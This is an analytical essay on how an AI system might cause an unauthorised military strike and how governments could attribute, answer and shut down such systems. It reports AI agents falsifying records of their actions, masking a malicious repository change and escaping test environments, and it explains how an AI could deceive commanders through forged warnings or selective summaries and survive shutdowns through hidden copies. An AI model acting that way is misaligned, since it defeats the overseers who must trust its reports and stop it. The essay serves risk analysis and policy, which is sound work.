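An intruder's chances depend heavily on whether someone reacts to its failures. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the intruder shut out. The chance that it succeeds first is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

If defenders shut it out after only 0.1% of failed attempts, the figure rises to about 50%. An alert that staff see and dismiss, like the one on 27 June, gives no protection in this calculation.

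After getting into the network, the system would still have to produce an order that equipment or people accept. Conventional weapons have fewer locks than nuclear ones, but people still have to load the launchers and arm, fuel and repair the aircraft. An order to prepare 20 bombers for an attack nobody had discussed would pass through hundreds of people, any of whom might question it. These barriers are weakest for weapons that are already prepared, such as a loaded missile battery on alert or an armed drone in a launch box.

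Governments are also connecting more of their military systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, which links sensors, commanders and forces across the services. The strategy uses AI to interpret incoming information, and one of its five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. This could put AI systems on networks that an outside intruder would struggle to reach, though it gives no software the authority to launch. A planning agent with legitimate access might be able to cause an unauthorized strike just by changing a target's coordinates in a mission that officers had already approved.

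The nuclear route is also one of the three that RAND examined in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They doubted that AI could use nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Even a war with all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely leave survivors, because people live in too many places and the smoke from burning cities would probably not cool the planet enough to kill everyone. Their assessment is mostly about what the warheads could do, so it gives little reason to doubt that an AI system could strike one state. An AI system that obtained a single warhead could destroy a city without coming close to causing extinction.

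### Deceiving the people who can fire

An AI system that deceived a general with a false warning or a forged order would avoid most of the technical barriers to a strike, because the general already has crews, fuel and the right codes.

People with authority have believed false messages before. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a fake news story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and neither side moved any forces. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues.

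A forged military order is less likely to work. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was badly made, the government had warned people to expect such a video, and Zelensky quickly published a denial. The soldiers kept fighting. An order to attack a new country would be even more surprising, and the officer who received it would have good reason to call headquarters to check. A nuclear crew might not call, but it would reject an order without the right codes.

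An AI system without launch codes could still use a false warning to persuade the person who holds them. A fake report of a missile launch would have to match satellite and radar data. In June 1980, officers recognised a false alarm partly because their displays were inconsistent. A lie about a rival's long-term plans would be harder to disprove, but a government would have months to look for other evidence. Deception would probably work best during a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and have little time to check.

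The July agents showed some ability to deceive in this way, but little sign of aiming the deception at people. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the reasoning they saw was about fooling the automatic scorer, though they may have missed subtler cases. One agent did write a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository, which a human reviewer could have read. Others simply requested access to private datasets, and a few got it.

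If a president attacks because of a software mistake, that is a recommended strike. The strike is unauthorised if the software falsified a warning to bring it about, even though the president still gave the order. Investigators could tell the two cases apart only if they had records that the system could not have changed.

A system might also influence a decision without inventing anything. Jensen and colleagues oppose using language models to make nuclear decisions, but point out that the models may still shape the information that reaches the people who decide. Suppose a model summarises 500 intelligence reports on a neighbour and leaves out the 20 most reassuring ones. An officer could check every sentence against its source and find no error, and would discover the omission only by reading the missing reports.

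## How would governments and the public react?

The attacked state's leaders would see missiles arriving or a power grid failing, but could not tell from either whether a person or an AI system had decided to attack. They would probably have to respond before they knew, while the government that owned the system tried to explain the attack.

### Finding out who attacked

Ballistic missiles fired from land are the easiest to attribute, because radar can trace their path back to the launch area within minutes. Drones and cruise missiles fly low and can change course, so the direction they approach from reveals much less about where they were launched. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil plants. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it.

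A cyberattack can take months to trace. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the American and British governments did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018. Hugging Face also did not know at first who was behind the July 2026 attack.

This kind of evidence can identify a weapon and the state that owns it, but not how the order to fire came about. The records of that are on the attacker's computers. The attacked state might intercept calls in which the attacker's officers sounded surprised. Otherwise it would depend mostly on what the attacker chose to reveal.

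### Responsibility for a machine's attack

A government whose AI launched a strike would gain little legal protection by blaming the AI. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under these rules, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. The articles don't mention AI, and a missile battery's software is not a soldier, but a court would probably still treat the strike as an act of the state because officers chose to connect the software to the missiles and switch it on. The state would then have to stop any continuing attack and pay for the damage.

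It is harder to hold a government responsible for a strike by an AI system that did not belong to its military. If a private company's AI agent hijacked a missile battery and fired it, the government could argue that the strike was not its own act, though it might still be responsible for failing to secure its weapons.

Even if a state is responsible for the damage, the victim may not have the right to hit back. Lawyers disagree about whether an unintended strike is an "armed attack", which would permit self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice noted a lack of evidence that certain mines and a missile had been aimed specifically at the United States, and some lawyers infer from this that intent matters. Self-defence must also be necessary. If the strike is over and no other is coming, retaliation is only punishment, but the victim can't be sure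 that it won't be struck again.

### Why "our AI did it" might not be believed

A government that attacked on purpose would have good reason to claim it was an accident. Cohen's *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical case that Nathan Leys proposed in 2018. A Russian anti-aircraft system near the Syria-Turkey border shoots down a Turkish military plane, and Russia says its autonomous monitoring system may have malfunctioned. Turkey cannot check this and demands American military action under the NATO treaty. Cohen argues that autonomous weapons make it easier for leaders to deny responsibility, but also that an accident can do enough damage to cause a crisis even if both sides accept that it was unintentional.

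Pakistan did not retaliate after a real missile accident in 2022. On 9 March, India fired a BrahMos cruise missile that came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. By Pakistan's account it was unarmed, and it killed nobody. India waited two days before blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan called the explanation simplistic, asked why India had not told it immediately and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. India later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, which suggests that the first explanation was at best incomplete. Pakistan might have reacted very differently if the missile had hit a city.

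Disbelief does not always lead to escalation either. Many Iranian leaders thought the USS *Vincennes* had deliberately shot down their airliner in 1988. Some historians think this belief helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks later, because they feared the United States was about to join the war. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

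How much a claim of accident is worth depends on how often a liar would make it. Suppose the victim's leaders initially see a 10% chance that the strike was unintended. They think a government that had really lost control would say so 90% of the time, and one that had attacked on purpose would tell the same story half the time. After hearing the claim, they should put the chance of an accident at

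(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

Suppose the attacker also lets foreign officers inspect its launch records. If an honest government would make the claim and open its records 60% of the time, and a lying one would do so only 2% of the time, the chance that the claim is true rises to about 77%. These figures are placeholders, but the claim becomes believable only when the attacker does something that a liar would have strong reason to avoid.

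### What could make the claim credible

An immediate stand-down is the most visible step. The attacker could ground its bombers, move missile launchers back to their bases and disconnect the system that fired, and satellites could confirm some of this within hours. A government planning a second wave would be reluctant to stand down. But a government that wanted only a single raid, for example on a nuclear reactor, would lose little by doing so afterwards, so the signal is weakest after a limited preventive strike. A stand-down also leaves the attacker more exposed if the victim retaliates anyway.

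The attacker could also send the victim's air defences the routes and targets of missiles already in the air. A Tomahawk cruise missile takes about an hour to fly 900 kilometres, which might be enough time, but a ballistic missile would leave far less. A deliberate attacker would seem to have little reason to give this warning.

Shared logs could show which software produced the order and whether any officer approved it. Militaries would hesitate to hand them over because the logs would also reveal how the weapons work. The logs could also be false, and some of the agents in the July attack falsified theirs. A state could reduce this problem by regularly giving a neutral country a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. This would show that nobody had rewritten the logs after the strike, but not that they were originally accurate.

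A direct line between leaders makes all of this faster. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk starting a war. But a line only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

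### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how American officials and analysts might respond to an attack by AI agents in *Infinite Potential*. They ran the same two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a different group of 11 to 14 players each time. The players, who needed no preparation, acted as members of a National Security Council committee that advises the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

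In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they were trying to do.

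The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Relationship with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China wanted as a member |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks before the agents spread further | Rapid cooperation |

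The players thought they could not confront China and cooperate with it at the same time. If the United States rushed forces towards Taiwan, China would have little reason to share information about its networks or let American experts help secure them. But if China was the attacker, the United States might lose its chance to protect Taiwan by waiting. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them respond more aggressively. A wrong guess about the attacker in the first week could therefore make the right response much harder in the second.

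Players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they concluded that the government was poorly equipped to do this selectively. It would need to know which systems were in use and get quick cooperation from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad.

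The exercise is better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what a government would do. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, based on Smith and colleagues' breakdown of the groups. One group was all officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 players. The researchers did not report how many players favoured each response, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs.

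All the players represented one country, so nobody played a Chinese leader deciding whether to believe the Americans. The attack was a cyberattack that nobody had claimed. After a missile strike, the state that was hit might identify the missiles' owner within minutes and then have to decide whether the owner had meant to fire them. The players never faced that question, because the second briefing stated as fact that the agents were uncontrolled. A real president might hear this from a rival government with an obvious reason to lie.

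### A line between Washington and Beijing

In every run, players wanted a back channel to China about uncontrolled AI to be set up before a crisis. On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The channel was still under development on 11 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, gave no start date and did not explain how alerts would work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

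In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that the US and Chinese governments must first require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country is a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly. A channel for technical staff might be too slow for that. Governments would probably also be less willing to report a fault in their own missile forces than a company's mistake.

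Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

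The understanding might make leaders slightly less tempted to claim falsely that a strike was an accident, because a leader who blamed a machine for a major strike would also be admitting that his country had broken its word or lost control of its weapons. But an honest leader would face the same embarrassment, and might therefore delay admitting a real accident.

### Would the public panic?

Players in two of the four RAND runs discussed the public, and in the first turn they wanted to prevent panic that would interfere with the government's response. Disaster research gives limited support to this worry, which is common among officials. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying disasters around 1950, found that people rarely fled wildly or abandoned others. Lee Clarke reached a similar conclusion in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). John Drury and colleagues collected accounts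 from survivors of the July 2005 London transport bombings and found many descriptions of strangers helping one another and few of selfish behaviour.

Frightened people may still do things that officials don't want. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left the area. Most of them left out of caution rather than panic, because the danger was invisible and the information they received was confusing. An attack on a country by an AI system might cause a similar reaction on a much larger scale, with blocked roads and empty shops.

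The closest precedent involving missiles is a false alarm in Hawaii. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a state employee who had mistaken a drill for a real attack sent an alert to phones across the islands warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to take shelter and said that this was not a drill. The governor knew within minutes that the alert was false, but he was slow to post this on Twitter because, he later said, he had forgotten his password. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

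Sarah DeYoung and colleagues (2019) surveyed people about what they did during the alert. Many looked for confirmation, contacted their families or tried to find shelter, and many did not know where to go. In one widely shared video, adults lowered children into a storm drain to protect them. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied Twitter posts from that morning (Murthy and colleagues, 2019). Before the correction, people mostly shared the warning, tried to check it and expressed fear. Afterwards, more expressed anger and distrust of the authorities.

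The alert caused fear and confusion, but there was little sign of mass panic. It is weak evidence of how people would react to a real strike, because no missile landed, the alarm was over in less than an hour, and nobody had to compete for food or fuel. People who answer a survey or post on Twitter may also differ from those who do not. The distrust may matter more for the AI scenario, because people might ignore the next instruction from a government that had already sent a false alarm or denied that its software was at fault.

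Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that officials who expect panic can make a disaster worse, for example by withholding information. In the scenario, a government might hide the AI system's role in the strike to keep its public calm. If the truth came out, the attacked state would have another reason to think the strike was deliberate.

The RAND players also disagreed about what civilians should do once they knew that AI agents were responsible. Some wanted the public to help, perhaps even by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2020, when people in Britain set fire to dozens of mobile phone masts after false rumours linked 5G networks to the coronavirus. Crowds might similarly attack data centres that had nothing to do with the strike.

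In the attacked country, public demand for revenge might be a bigger problem than panic. President Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% less than two weeks afterwards, and most Americans supported military action. A leader who accepted another government's claim that faulty software caused the attack could look weak next to one who promised to retaliate.

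### Calls to stop in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but it gives some evidence of how people respond when AI systems get out of control. About a week after OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them, but did not call for a halt. They said they were concerned that such research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results.

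The timing suggests that the attack prompted the letter, but organisers may have been preparing it for longer. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account in the Stanford Review, claims that effective altruists planned the wider campaign. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Much of the article's evidence consists of personal and financial links, and two nonprofit groups did support the letter. That makes the letter weaker evidence of spontaneous alarm, though the signatories may still have been sincere.

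Companies did stop some of their own work. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI model got limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models.

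That second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of its restricted environments and the company had fixed the flaws they found. By late November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. The pauses show that a company can stop training quickly when it decides to, but OpenAI also decided when it was safe to resume.

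The US government has not imposed a slowdown on AI development, though some members of Congress want one. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump has rejected rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports, but on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), and he continued to promote building data centres. Voters from both parties had opposed unlimited growth of data centres in that month's midterm elections, but local critics complained mainly about noise and environmental damage, not about losing control of AI.

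A strike that killed thousands would put far more pressure on governments than these incidents did. It would also give the government that owned the system a stronger reason to keep it running. OpenAI lost some days of work when it paused, but its rivals did not attack it. A government that disconnected its targeting software to prove that a strike was an accident might need the software an hour later if the other side didn't believe the explanation and retaliated.

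## Could people switch the systems off?

Disconnecting a launcher has no effect on a missile that has already left it, and closing one data centre may not stop a program that also runs in ten others. The table separates four levels of shutdown. The times it gives are rough and assume that the system does not resist.

| What has to stop | Who holds the switch | How fast it works | What it breaks | Weapons already launched or out of contact |
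|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon | Its crew or operator | Seconds, if there is a link | One attack | Some drones and cruise missiles can turn away, but ballistic missiles cannot |
| A command system | Its commander and administrators | Minutes to hours | Targeting, and perhaps warning and communications | They follow their last orders |
| A developer's data centres | The developer and its cloud providers | Minutes to hours | The service for every customer | Usually no effect |
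| A system spread across many networks | No single person or body | Days, if it works at all | Possibly power, payments and food supplies | Usually no effect |

### Recalling one weapon

In the late 1950s the US Air Force wanted a way to send bombers towards the Soviet Union on a warning that might prove false. The crews flew to a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a radio failure would not cause an attack. A ballistic missile cannot turn back. American test missiles carry explosives that let a safety officer destroy them in flight, but armed ones do not, partly for fear that an enemy might learn the destruct code. Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can receive a different target by satellite, so a crew could probably divert one into the sea.

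A weapon that has lost contact does whatever its makers chose in advance. Many drones fly home or land when they lose their radio link, while the Russian V2U can reportedly find a target without one. Some rules limit that choice. A 1907 treaty requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended time and area has to break off or ask an operator.

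Shutting down when contact is lost is a sensible default for a weapon in peacetime, but in a war it lets an enemy easily disarm the weapon by jamming its signal. A time limit partly solves this. A drone set to shut itself down 40 minutes after take-off will do so whether or not anyone can reach it. Jamming can't make it shut down sooner, though the drone could still hit the wrong country within those 40 minutes.

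### Disabling a command system

An officer in charge of a system like Maven could revoke its permissions or have administrators turn off its servers, perhaps within minutes. Units that already had their orders would still carry them out unless told to stop. Staff would have to contact every ship, squadron and battery, and each would have to check that the cancellation was genuine. A submarine that listens for messages only at set times might not receive it for hours.

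Armies also build command systems to survive an attack, with spare headquarters, duplicate data and aircraft that can take over if a command bunker is lost. These precautions could keep faulty software running after someone switches off the main copy. To shut it down completely, administrators would need an up-to-date list of every copy and the authority to access them all.

Cutting the whole network might be quicker, but it could be dangerous. In a country with a system like the Soviet Perimeter, cutting off military headquarters would meet one of the two conditions for passing launch authority to officers in a bunker. Disconnecting the AI and leaving communications running would be better, but that works only if engineers have kept the two separate.

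### Closing a developer's data centres

Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox points out. A developer can still stop its own service fairly quickly, because its staff control the software that starts each copy. A power company would probably take longer to stop it, because large data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators.

The developer may be unable to stop every copy of a model. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. Anthropic, for example, may be unable to reach the copy of Claude it delivered to the Pentagon. If so, closing every data centre Anthropic uses would cut off hospitals and companies that rely on Claude but leave the military's copy running.

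In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) doubts that closing just two or three data centres would often be the right response. If closing one data centre could not contain an incident, it would probably involve many copies of an AI system or many cooperating agents, so authorities might have to go almost directly from closing one data centre to restricting whole networks.

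### Costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, limits his framework to incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible", a definition he takes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. A response plan can help only in the extremely costly cases, so he recommends spending money beforehand to turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones. For example, robots could contain hardware that stops working unless it regularly receives a cryptographic code from people, and power stations could have physical switches that no hacker can override.

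He also separates accidents from incidents in which a system works against people. It would be an accident if two early-warning systems kept reacting to each other's alerts. He would handle accidents with circuit breakers, automatic rules like the ones that halt stock trading during a crash. An AI agent that forged a launch order would be an adversary. Against an adversary, he recommends increasingly severe steps that leaders authorise one at a time and keep in place until they verify that the threat is gone. If leaders lifted them too early, a hidden copy of the agent might restart when the networks come back.

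The mildest measures in Gruetzemacher's framework affect at most a single data centre. The next class closes groups of data centres or parts of the network. The most severe shuts down power and production, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. He suggests using each class only when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the measure would do. This rule is reasonable in principle but hard to apply early in an incident, when a government knows how much damage a shutdown would do but can only guess how much harm the AI will do. He does not explain how people would detect an incident and confirm what was happening, and he acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear.

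*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to raising the alarm in companies' safety frameworks. The alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 shows why this matters, because the staff on call saw it and let the test continue. Somani and colleagues recommend written escalation procedures, regular drills, mandatory reporting and tracking of computing resources. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

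### RAND's three last resorts

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do quickly and alone about an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the American government's survival. He examines an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools, and finds serious problems with all three.

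A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, and the fastest part of the pulse causes sudden high voltages in wires. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small electronic components. An explosion less than 100 kilometres up could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 of them. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at that strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about

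0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The explosions would also have to be spaced out while the atmosphere recovered, and nobody knows how long that would take.

Buildings would protect much of the equipment from the pulse. Windowless metal walls reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be similarly shielded. Vermeer doubts that anyone could learn how much equipment would survive except by setting off a real pulse. The pulse might badly damage the power grid, but people need the grid too, and an AI system with backups or shielded robots might recover before they did. The operation would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers.

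An electromagnetic pulse seems especially unsuitable for stopping a military system. The Pentagon has a standard for shielding command facilities with the most urgent missions against such pulses, so hospitals might lose their equipment while the computers that ordered the strike kept working. In the scenario, the attack would already have put other states' forces on alert.

The internet has no main switch, but it could be shut down without nuclear weapons. Networks use the border gateway protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the big backbone companies withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Egypt's government did something similar in January 2011, when it ordered a handful of providers to disconnect and took most of the country offline for about five days. To do this worldwide, the United States would need to control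 nearly all the backbone companies, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably based abroad.

Shutting down the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, would take time to have an effect and might not stop an AI system, which could use the numerical addresses directly. Twelve organisations operate the domain name system's 13 root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But there are nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world, and many other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.

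People could also disconnect the internet's physical equipment. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. But satellites and private connections would still work, and disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would have to find the remaining copies without using the internet. A shutdown might not affect a system on a separate military network.

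The third option is to use AI tools against the rogue system. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. It would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system might have to steal its computing power. But the tool might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too. An off-switch in the vermin would help people remove them later, but the rogue system might find the switch first.

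Vermeer considers the AI tools more promising but highly speculative. He suggests that governments might use them first, then restrict the internet, and use the electromagnetic pulse last. The order matters because a hunter/killer AI needs working networks to reach its targets, and a pulse could damage the data centres that AI runs on.

Vermeer deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better than a pulse when people know where the system is. They may well know this for military software that has struck a neighbour, since its owner installed it and knows where at least the official copies are. The last resorts matter mainly if the system has copied itself elsewhere. In that case, Vermeer expects governments to depend on quick, coordinated local action, which would require agreements made before the crisis.

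### Legal powers to order a shutdown

A government can switch off its own army's software without a new law. In the United States, the president or the defence secretary can order it, and commanders can do so for the systems they run. Private systems are harder to switch off. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war, but Congress wrote it for telephones and telegraphs. No president has used it to shut down the internet, and it is uncertain whether it applies to data centres.

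Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in several laws and proposals, including California's Senate Bill 53. That law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It does not give officials the power to shut a model down. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

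The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The act also requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems safely, though that duty does not apply yet. However, the act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If an army's own software launched a strike, officials would therefore have to rely mostly on the military chain of command to switch it off.

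The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deployment. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers be required to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, after which the agency could coordinate its containment.

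A law like this needs to define an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, similar to those in California's law and the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. This similarity might make it easier for the United States and China to agree on a definition. But officials can count deaths only after they occur. A threshold based on warning signs, such as an AI system sending orders that no officer had approved, would allow an earlier shutdown but cause more false alarms.

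### Stopping during a war

A government that could stop its military AI might still fear that doing so would leave it defenceless. Suppose two hostile states, A and B, both depend on such systems. The table shows each outcome's value to A, followed by its value to B.

| | B stops | B keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A keeps running | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the chance, in A's view, that B will stop. Stopping is worth 3p to A on average. Keeping its system running is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Stopping is therefore better if

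3p > 1 + p, which means p > 0.5.

State A should switch off its AI system only if it thinks state B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Both states would be better off if both systems were off, but if each doubts that the other will switch off its system, both will keep theirs running.

Now suppose that a state that keeps running alone gets 4, perhaps because it can win the war against an enemy that has switched its system off. For A, keeping its system running is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. This is always 1 more than stopping is worth, so A does better by running even if B is certain to stop. B faces the same choice, so both keep running and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had stopped.

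Verification can change this. Suppose a state that stops also checks on the other and can restart its own system. Let q be the chance that it catches a holdout early enough to restart before suffering any harm, in which case both states get 1. Stopping is then the better choice if p is greater than (1 − q) ÷ 2 in the first version of the game, or (1 − q) ÷ 2q in the second.

| Chance of catching a holdout in time | Confidence needed if a lone holdout gets 2 | Confidence needed if a lone holdout gets 4 |
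|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% | Stopping never pays |
| 50% | More than 25% | More than 50% |
| 80% | More than 10% | More than 12.5% |
| 90% | More than 5% | More than about 6% |

In the second version, stopping is worthwhile only if q, the chance of catching a holdout and restarting in time, is more than one in three. If restarting takes six hours and the enemy's missiles arrive in 30 minutes, q is close to zero, however good the inspectors are. Satellites can't check whether a program is running, but inspectors in a server room could, as long as the owner had not moved a copy elsewhere. The two states could also stop in stages, beginning with the software for one type of missile, so that neither risked everything on a single check.

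The choice also depends on how much a state trusts its own system. If leaving a faulty system on lowers its owner's payoff by more than 1 point whatever the other state does, the owner does better to stop in both versions, even alone. The dilemma is therefore worst for software that seems to work but might be dangerous.

A state that can fight without AI has less to fear from switching its systems off. If its submarines can still retaliate, its payoff for switching off alone might be 1 instead of 0. That would remove the risk of switching off in the first version, but not the temptation to keep the systems on in the second. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture", in which people rely on AI for years and lose the skills to manage without it. A military that no longer practised planning by hand would find it harder each year to switch its AI off.

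### Sabotage by a rival

A rival might try to shut down a state's AI without its consent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage already deters great powers from racing to superintelligence. Rivals would have reason to intervene because a state that built such a system could dominate them if it kept control and endanger everyone if it lost control. They call this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

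The sabotage would begin with spying and could escalate to secretly spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to bombing the data centre. The target would struggle to protect itself by building underground, which Hendrycks and colleagues estimate would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. To keep sabotage from turning into a wider war, they want states to make clear in advance how it would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, allow inspections and set up joint off-switches.

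Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI projects to use the threat of sabotage sensibly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state might miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a harmless project by mistake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a project would have to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its model, but not so secure that a rival government couldn't observe and damage it.

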